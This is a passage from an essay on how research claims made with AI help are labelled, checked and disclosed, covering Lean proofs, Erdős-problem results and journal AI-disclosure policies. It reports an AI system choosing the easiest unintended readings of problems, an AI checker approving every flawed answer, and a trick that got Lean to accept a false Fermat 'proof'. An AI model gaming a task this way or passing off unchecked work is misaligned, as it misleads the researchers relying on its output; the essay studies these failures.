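| lit-retrieved | Source found | 3 |
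| ai-confirmed | An AI system confirmed it | 51 |
| human-confirmed | A person confirmed it | 21 |
| source-vendored | Copy of the source stored with the project | 10 |
| lit-read | Source read | 0 |

These numbers add up to 87, but the manuscript has only 37 claims, so the count apparently includes most or all of its 51 sources as well. A reader therefore can't tell how many claims a person confirmed.

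The states also mix different kinds of fact. "Source-vendored" describes where a file is, "human-confirmed" describes who made a judgment, and neither shows what comparison that person made. F(AI)²R concedes that no check on the record can guarantee that the person who signed off read the source carefully instead of skimming the abstract. A Claude agent wrote that document under the direction of the project's human author, Florian Krebs. F(AI)²R's *User contributions* explains that Krebs keeps a separate log because the grades alone do not show what he contributed.

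People sign things they haven't read for ordinary reasons, such as a deadline or trust in a colleague. Accepting a claim still identifies someone to question, but it is evidence about the claim only when the person also records a check that someone else could repeat.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof comes closest to removing the need to trust whoever did the work. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The result is equally reliable whether a person or an AI agent wrote the proof.

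In August 2026 Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the work, which took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of Lean. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

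The proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, and nobody has to read them all to trust the result. If an agent states a false lemma, Lean will not accept a proof of it. If an agent states a true lemma that differs from the one it meant, Lean's kernel will reject any later step that doesn't follow. The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several false ones. This saved effort, but the correctness of the theorem does not depend on it.

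Readers do need to confirm a few things about a Lean proof:

1. The proof has no `sorry`, a word that lets an author leave a step unproved.
2. It relies only on axioms that mathematicians accept. Lean has three standard ones and can list those that a proof uses.
3. The formal statement, including every definition it uses, says what the report says.

The Fermat proof passes all three checks. It has no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community mathematics library. The statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can judge it without understanding any of the proof.

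*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the axioms matter. The company found that a Lean function for cutting up text had a mathematical definition that disagreed with its compiled version. For one extremely large input, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. Researchers used the disagreement to prove that an empty text was not empty, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean then displayed blue ticks beside a short "proof" of Fermat's theorem.

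The false proof relied on a command that trusts Lean's compiler, not on a flaw in the kernel. The command added a fourth entry to the list of axioms, which anyone who printed the list would see. Lean's developers have since fixed the function. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Running a second, separately written checker, as Anthropic did, is a sensible precaution.

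Xena says that Lean code carries an important signal, but advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated code before relying on it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and nobody has yet tested that code systematically. Three papers released without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

Confirming the statement takes more work when a theorem has complicated definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups,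 formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and used a different argument.

According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group is either one of 26 sporadic groups or a member of one of three broad classes: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type. If someone defined "of Lie type" so loosely that every finite group qualified, the formal theorem would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would rightly accept it, but it would not be the classification theorem. Specialists can rule this out by reading the definitions, which is far less work than reading 43.1 million lines of proof.

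### Correct answers to unintended questions

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems by Paul Erdős then marked "Open" in an online database. Aletheia, which writes in ordinary mathematical prose, returned 212 answers that its own checking component had approved. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
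|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row contained valid mathematics. But the problems were loosely worded, and Aletheia tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen at once that Erdős could not have meant it. Translating all 200 answers into Lean would have exposed the flawed ones, but would not have separated these 50 from the 13 that answered the intended questions, because a formal statement can accurately express an unintended reading.

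Even experts sometimes don't know which reading of a problem is right. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a Lean proof by an AI system called Aristotle, and describes it as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem by itself with no earlier solution known. When Aristotle's users began, the website's wording of the problem was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear, so people had to agree on what the question was before anyone could call it solved.

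A claim of novelty needs its own check. For five of the 13 good answers, Aletheia found a published solution. For another four, it worked out a solution, but people later found an earlier one. One of those four problems was nearly identical to a 2012 exam question for selecting China's olympiad team, and the answer to another appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The remaining four answers, two complete solutions and two partial ones, appear to be new.

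*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia only located, and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The survey counts five answers as apparently new, one more than Feng and colleagues' own table, which lists problem 935 as a rediscovery. A label of "new" therefore needs a date and a description of the search, since another old paper could overturn that label without affecting a label of "proved".

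AI systems have improved a great deal since that test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chose 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, allowed $300 for each, and formally verified every solution. It found that a current system can solve interesting open problems without help. Choosing the problems beforehand makes it harder to count a trivial answer as a success, but formal verification still depends on someone writing each formal statement correctly.

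### Labelling an abstract

An invented abstract shows how labels might work in practice. It describes a method for scheduling operations in hospitals:

> (1) Existing methods can take hours to schedule a large hospital. (2) The new method always finishes within n² steps for n operations. (3) On 500 days of past records, it reduced average waiting time by 12%. (4) A second hospital saw a similar reduction. (5) The method works because it places long operations first.

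| Claim | Origin | Check | Checker | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing model, from a literature search | Source lookup, including the cited passage | Second author | Page of the cited article |
| 2 | AI research agent | Formal proof; comparison of the formal statement with the sentence | Lean kernel; first author | Proof file and list of axioms |
| 3 | AI research agent, run 18 | Rerun of the saved code on the same records | Third author | Code, data version and result file |
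| 4 | Surgeon at the second hospital | None recorded | None | None |
| 5 | Writing model | None recorded | None | None |

An AI agent generated claim 2, which has the strongest support in the abstract. The surgeon supplied claim 4, which is merely asserted. The surgeon may well be right and may have data, but readers can't tell from the report. Labeling the whole abstract "AI-assisted" would have hidden this difference between the claims.

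The table has no column for acceptance because the first author accepted all five sentences, so every row would show the same name. That name belongs on the report. The checker column is for people and programs that examined something specific.

Even an accurate label can be misread. The proof behind claim 2 concerns a mathematical description of the method. If the program in run 18 differs from that description, it might take much longer on the hospital's computer. Someone would have to compare the two, and no row in the table records a comparison. Each label should also give the version of the sentence that the checker saw, because changing "12%" to "21%" afterwards would leave the old check attached to a new claim.

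### Combined claims and interpretations

Suppose the paper concludes that other hospitals can expect shorter waits. This conclusion depends on claims 3 and 4 and on the assumption that other hospitals resemble these two. Its label should list the claims it depends on and any check of the reasoning that connects them. The conclusion should never get the same label as its best-supported part. Otherwise, the computer's check of claim 2 would make readers more confident in a prediction about patients.

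Giving a conclusion the same label as its weakest supporting claim can overstate how reliable the conclusion is. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Interpretations such as claim 5 are harder to check, and they were the kind of Kosmos statement that held up least often. Authors can sometimes make an interpretation testable. Here they could place the long operations at random and keep the rest of the method the same. If the 12% saving disappeared, that would support claim 5, and the label could cite that run.

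When no test can settle whether an interpretation is right, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite would have a person or a different AI agent judge it against the evidence and the reasoning behind it. That is reasonable as long as the label describes the check as a judgment. A label such as "one expert reviewer thought the explanation plausible" is modest but useful, while "verified" would be misleading.

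Another option is to leave the claim out. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to turn papers on perovskite solar cells into structured records, and measure how reliable each category of data is. A second team of agents drafts claims from the records, and the system withholds any that depend on an unreliable category. For example, it withheld claims about how long the cells last, because papers scatter that information across text, figures and supplements, and models often extract it wrongly. But the reliability scores apply to whole categories, so they can't show whether a particular value is right.

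### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Review by another model is inexpensive, and authors will be tempted to use it for everything. Its value depends on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the writing model. Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the reviewer catches 90% of the false ones. On average, one false claim remains. If the reviewer shares half of the writing model's errors and always misses those, but still catches 90% of the rest, an average of 5.5 false claims remain.

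Yao and colleagues had 18 models extract the same kinds of data from papers and found strong signs of shared errors. Nearly all the models had difficulty with the same items, and strong and weak models alike had trouble attaching a value to the right device, processing step or test condition. When several models agree about such a value, they may all have made the same mistake.

Written rules helped the checking models, mostly by stopping them from rejecting correct values in unfamiliar wording. But two of the ten openly released models tested as checkers accepted wrong values instead, and the rules did not make them stricter. Reporting only how often a checker agrees with experts could hide this fault, because most values are easy to judge.

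Aletheia's checking component runs on the same base model as the component that writes the solutions. It usefully cut 700 problems to 212 candidates for people to read, but it also approved all 137 of the answers that mathematicians later found fundamentally flawed. "Reviewed by a model" would therefore have been a poor reason to believe any one of the candidates.

Labels should therefore name the reviewing model and version, so that readers can see whether the same model wrote the claim. They should also state what the reviewer had access to. A different model that reads only the draft may be less useful as a reviewer than the model that wrote the claim, if the latter can access the data and rerun the code.

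### The cost of labels

Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite admit that following their principles by hand would be mentally taxing, and they leave most of the record-keeping to AI agents. F(AI)²R's record gives an idea of the scale, with 1,607 separate statements for a manuscript with 37 claims, or more than 40 per claim. Yet none of its 26 recorded activities links to a transcript of the session in which it took place.

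Software can fill in much of a label from the provenance record. Authors could label the claims in the abstract and the results those claims depend on, and treat everything else as unchecked unless they state otherwise. Some errors in the background sections would go unlabeled, but readers seldom rely heavily on those sections.

An agent can get a claim's status label wrong. Software can confirm that a proof file exists and that Lean accepts it, or that a named run produced the stated result, but it can't confirm that the first author compared the formal statement with the sentence it formalizes. The author needs to attest to that comparison in a signed or logged statement.

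Checking takes most of the work. Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems in about a week, and the mathematicians then needed nearly two more weeks, until 21 December, just to narrow the candidates for their specialists. A team that can't do that much checking can still write "none recorded" beside a claim, which takes almost no effort and lets readers decide whether to check it themselves.

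## Disclosure: what authors report and how readers respond

Most leading journals now require disclosure, a statement of how the authors used AI in producing a report. This is much simpler than putting a status label on every claim. A disclosure covers only the AI and may be one sentence long, whereas a contribution statement covers people as well as software, and an interaction card lists the exchanges between them.

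Suppose a chemist has an AI agent run a set of simulations and write the paper, then adds this disclosure: "We used an AI agent to run the simulations and draft the manuscript, and we reviewed its output." Readers learn that a model wrote the prose, but not whether anyone reran the main simulation or how thorough the review was. The chemist might have spent a week checking the logs or an hour reading the finished draft.

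### What the rules require

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which opens the section that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added in January 2026, asks authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. The same principle applies to reviewers and editors. Authors must describe their use in the cover letter and, where it fits, in the paper. They must also review what the AI produced, but ICMJE does not ask them to report how they reviewed it.

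The publisher PLOS updated its AI policy in 2026, and PLOS Medicine (2026) explained the recent changes in an editorial on 2 December. According to Enago's March summary, *PLOS AI Guidelines*, authors must name the tools, describe how they used them and evaluated the output, and specify which parts of the article AI affected. A reader of a PLOS paper should therefore find some account of how the authors checked the AI output.

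Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) announced new guidelines in September. Under these guidelines, book and article authors should be open about any significant use of AI tools and are responsible for verifying AI-generated content. The announcement does not mention any duty to report that verification.

STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, has written a vocabulary for such rules. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) defines nine activities, including polishing language, drafting text, translating, making graphs from data and finding references. Each publisher decides which to allow and which ones authors must declare. The ninth activity is presenting AI-made content as if it were real data, which few authors would disclose.

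STM's classification covers only manuscript preparation. It includes using AI to tidy the code behind an analysis, but not to write that code, which STM counts as part of the research. The classification therefore omits most of what a sceptical reader would ask about a paper by an AI research agent.

The 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity focused on AI disclosure, and in July *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft of a broader standard for public comment. The draft covers the whole research process but, for now, applies only to peer-reviewed articles. Authors would disclose any use of AI that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they would ask whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about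 the use to understand how the research was done or judge its reliability.

Under this draft, authors would have to disclose a decision they delegated to AI even if a person later verified it. Several minor uses could also add up to one that needs disclosing. Authors would describe their use of AI under 18 headings, including idea generation, study design, data analysis, translation and editing.

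| Rule or proposal | Tools | Tasks | Checks | Individual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Name the tool | State the purpose | Authors must check, but need not report how | No |
| PLOS, as of March 2026 | Name the tool | Describe the use | Report how the authors evaluated the output | Affected parts of the article, but not claims |
| Oxford University Press, September 2026 | Disclose significant use | No list in the announcement | Authors must check; no reporting duty in the announcement | No |
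| STM, September 2025 | Left to publishers | Nine, all in preparing the manuscript | No | No |
| Draft global standard, July 2026 | Covers all kinds of AI | Eighteen, across research and writing | Undecided | No |

None of the five asks authors to say where each claim came from and how it was checked. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* comes a little closer by requiring authors to give details of which elements of the work AI generated. An element could be a single result, although most authors will probably take it to mean a figure or a section. The requirement also covers only where an element came from, not how it was checked.

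Lists of tasks also become less useful as AI does more. They work well for a biologist who used AI only to translate an abstract. But most of the 18 headings in the draft standard would apply to every paper produced by an agent such as The AI Scientist, whether or not anyone had checked the results.

### How many authors disclose

Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers worldwide. Of these, 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, 44% worried that disclosing it would make others think less of their work, and only 36% kept records of their use during research. The rest would have to write a detailed disclosure from memory. One respondent wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and said this was because they were unsure what to disclose.

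This confusion has some basis in the rules. Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, authors need not declare a grammar check but must declare AI edits that substantively change sentence structure. The draft global standard would generally exempt "polishing". An author who asks a chatbot to smooth a clumsy paragraph might therefore have to declare the edit at one journal but not another.

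In the same survey, 80% said they always cross-check AI output. People tend to describe themselves as careful, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, researchers must be doing a lot of checking that readers never hear about.

Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, who include most of the team behind the draft standard, cite another 2026 survey in which around a third of researchers said they had never disclosed AI use when publishing. Some of them may have used AI only to correct grammar, so this figure does not measure how many broke disclosure rules.

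*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) examined the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI use by authors, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Their method works for large groups of papers but can't classify individual ones. AI text increased from 2023 onwards, at much the same rate in journals with and without policies.

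This finding is weaker evidence against disclosure policies than the paper's title suggests. Disclosure rules aren't meant to reduce AI use, so growing use doesn't show that they failed. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 with searchable full text, 76 disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure.

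This ratio compares a measure of text with a count of papers, so He and Bu aren't quite right to read it as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. If many authors each used AI for a few paragraphs, there would be more than 40 users per disclosure. But much of that text may be light editing that journals exempt from disclosure. The count of 76 covers statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so it may have missed some in the separate declaration sections that some journals require.

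Two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with an AI policy, close to the share of journals that had one (about 70%). A policy therefore seems to have made little difference to whether authors disclosed, unless journals with policies publish far fewer papers than those without.

Journals that look at submissions find more disclosure. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals, in which 5.7% disclosed some AI use. Surveys put actual use at 50% to 76%. The orthopaedic review *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a study that reported AI use in 90% of papers and disclosure in 1%, but warns that detection software may have flagged papers wrongly.

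These studies differ too much in method to yield one rate of non-compliance, but all find that AI use is far more common than disclosure. They mostly cover people who had help with writing, and none measures how often authors disclose that an agent designed or ran the experiments.

### What silence tells a reader

When so few authors disclose, readers learn almost nothing from a paper without a disclosure. Suppose half the papers in a field involved substantial AI use and 5% of those disclose it. The share of silent papers that involved AI is then:

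(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%

A reader who started at 50% has barely changed that estimate. Readers who assume that a paper without a disclosure used no AI will trust such papers too much and, by comparison, judge papers that disclose AI use unfairly.

Weaver and colleagues point out that when a paper has no statement on AI use, its authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they thought unimportant, used it heavily and hidden it, or never considered whether to disclose it. One proposed remedy is to require a statement in every paper, even if it only confirms that no AI use met the threshold for disclosure. Journals already require such statements for conflicts of interest.

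Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that two medical journals, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight*, now require an explicit AI disclosure statement in every published paper. The statement must make clear which AI tools were used and for which tasks.

### Whether disclosure costs authors trust

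Jackson and colleagues write that authors should face no "penalty" for using AI. An editor can promise this for the journal but can't control what readers think. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway that tested readers' reactions. They asked 402 members of the American public about a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student.

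Participants judged delegating to the model less morally acceptable. They also trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate, lower-quality work. These findings partly support the fears of the 44% in Oxford's survey.

But the participants were not researchers, and Niszczota and Conway acknowledge that scientists, editors or reviewers might react differently. Participants knew which part of the research the model had done but not whether anyone had verified its output, so the experiment can't show whether a sentence such as "the second author reran the analysis" would have restored their trust. It also didn't test labels on individual claims.

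A fall in trust is sometimes justified. Readers should have less confidence in a language model's unchecked interpretation than in a measurement that someone has repeated, but a general disclosure of AI use lowers confidence in both.

A useful experiment would give researchers the same abstract, containing some planted false claims, with either no disclosure, a general disclosure, or a label on each claim showing what checks, if any, it had received. If the labels worked, confidence would fall for the unchecked claims and stay the same for the checked ones. A label that lowered confidence in every claim would be no better than a general disclosure.

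### The case for detailed, mandatory disclosure

The theoretical computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to urgently require detailed AI disclosures. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) draws on experience from the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected.

Of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obviously bad. The others were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the later proofs, which had no substance. SODA guarantees only that the abstract, references and first ten pages will be read.

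One submission's authors confirmed in their reply to reviewers that they had never read the paper. Language models had written all of it, and the authors wanted to see whether it would pass human review. They planned to use the reviewers' comments to train their system.

SODA required disclosure. Kretschmer found the policy too vague to be useful, since authors who broke it were rarely disciplined and few of those who disclosed honestly gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer also argues that scientists should be forthright in general and, when in doubt, give more detail than readers need.

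The experience at SODA supports asking for detailed disclosure more than it supports disclosure in general. A conference can hardly punish someone for breaking a vague rule. If the form had asked which authors had read every proof, the team that read none would have had to either admit it, in which case reviewers could have put the paper aside, or lie, in which case the organisers could have acted on the lie later. Kretschmer does not expect disclosure to solve every problem.

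The disclosure in Kretschmer's own essay is more specific than most. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find historical examples and legal precedents, recalled words from their definitions and helped with the bibliography, and a person did all the writing. A reader can see which parts to be wary of. But Kretschmer doesn't mention looking up the precedents or checking the references afterwards, and readers who want to rely on them need to know whether that was done.

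### The case that disclosure cannot supply warrant

Mirończuk, who works at a Polish research institute, argues that a disclosure documents how authors used a model but can't establish whether they are able to stand behind the resulting claims. The argument uses the idea of authorial warrant, an author's ability to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in their part of a paper. It can be set out in steps:

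1. Authors can responsibly put their names to a claim only if they have warrant for it.
2. A disclosure documents where and how they used a model.
3. An author can give a full and true account of this without being able to defend the claim.
4. Therefore even a complete disclosure does not establish warrant.

The third step depends on a distinction between routine and cognitive delegation. In routine delegation, a researcher who asks a model for references treats the list as a starting point, assesses every paper, and searches further where the review needs to be complete. The delegation is cognitive if the researcher instead accepts the model's choice of which evidence counts. In both cases, the researcher could truthfully write that they used a model to suggest citations.

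Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation if the author evaluates the result in a way that suits the task. For code, this means running tests and comparing with reference data, and for an interpretation it means considering alternatives. Like Stoyanov and Ilieva, Mirończuk wants authors to understand the reasoning but doesn't require them to be able to redo the work. Mirończuk also doesn't let authors use the model's output as their whole justification.

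The best way to test this is to question the author, as happens when a doctoral student defends a thesis or an author answers a referee. STOC's videos are a limited attempt at the same thing. Mirończuk would use the categories in disclosure forms mainly for planning and training. Where a journal already asks for a declaration of responsibility, authors would confirm that they had followed practices their field considers sound. Mirończuk admits that a dishonest author could sign this too, and that nobody has tested whether the proposals work.

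The conclusion seems right, but it matters less to readers than to supervisors. Warrant is a fact about a person's understanding, and someone who finds the paper ten years later can't question that person. Warrant also doesn't guarantee that a number is right. An author might explain a quantum method perfectly while the table shows the baseline's score under the method's name, and only a comparison with the result files would expose the error. This was the most common kind of error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers.

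Kretschmer and Mirończuk disagree less than their titles suggest. Mirończuk accepts that authors should document any use of AI that changes code, data or a procedure, and Kretschmer wants researchers to treat disclosure as a serious part of the work, not an extra chore. They differ mainly on what a journal should do next. Kretschmer would make the reporting rules stricter, while Mirończuk would focus on how researchers work.

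Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, suggests that researchers keep a short record as they work, listing the choices that AI shaped, including what to study, so that others can check those choices. Researchers would also have less to reconstruct from memory at submission.

### Making honest statements worth writing

Stricter reporting rules could increase the penalty for disclosing AI use, because authors who comply would reveal more while their competitors stayed silent. Requiring a statement on AI use in every paper would help, since disclosure would no longer single anyone out. Weaver and colleagues note drawbacks, including more paperwork and the risk of treating AI as uniquely suspect. The requirement still looks worthwhile for now, because an author who wants to hide heavy use would have to sign a false statement, which is harder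 to excuse than an omission.

Mirończuk's approach avoids advertising the use of AI but offers little protection to an author whose use becomes known. If readers react badly because they hear about the model before they hear about the checking, authors could report both in the same sentence. An experiment like the one outlined above could test whether this works.

Boilerplate could undermine both proposals. Elsevier recommends a fixed format for declarations, with a standard title and opening words. This makes them easy to find and compare, but also easy to paste in unchanged. The draft global standard includes the sample statement "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", which is general enough to fit any paper written with AI. A longer sample describes review by two authors, verification against primary sources and benchmarking "where applicable". It sounds more rigorous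 but would fit almost as many papers.

In a better sample disclosure, one named author reran all the analyses with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data, while another compared the AI-assisted interpretations with earlier studies. A colleague could ask the first author for the scripts. An agent can write a statement this specific as easily as a vague one, so the statement is most useful when it points to a saved file or log. Mirończuk's proposed confirmation of sound practice is more exposed to this problem because it is deliberately general.

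Detection software can do little to enforce either approach. *Disclosure is not documentation* (2026) cites comparative work concluding that AI detectors are too inaccurate, and possibly too biased, to be the sole basis for a misconduct decision. Detectors may wrongly flag researchers who write in English as a second language. Mirończuk also cites a warning that researchers may flatten their prose to avoid sounding like a machine. An editor who treats non-disclosure as misconduct, as ICMJE sometimes allows, will usually need stronger evidence than a detector's score.

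The Scientist quotes Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's study, who calls failure to disclose "a lie" and wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Glynn is right that the boundary is blurred, but if every corrected sentence required a disclosure, nearly every paper would carry one and readers would stop noticing them. It would be better to ask separate yes-or-no questions about tasks that affect the results, such as whether AI wrote analysis code or chose which runs to report.

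It is also easier to check those answers than to determine who or what wrote a sentence. An editor who doubts that a person reran the analysis can ask for the new output.

Detailed rules are hardest on small groups. A large laboratory can assign someone to keep records, and its authors can check one another's work. A researcher working alone could not meet a rule that required two reviewers. In Oxford's survey, the group that had gained most from AI also worried most about the burden of disclosing its use, and early-career researchers were more likely to belong to this group. Weaver and colleagues want a standard that is no harder to follow in places with little infrastructure or institutional support.

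Exempting language editing from disclosure removes some of the burden on people who write in a second language. The remaining disclosure can be short if it covers only the main results. Weaver and colleagues ask whether authors should report what AI did, what people checked and what nobody could check. A researcher working alone can report all of that in a few sentences, including "I did not rerun the second simulation". The only risk is that readers will trust the work less because of what it discloses.
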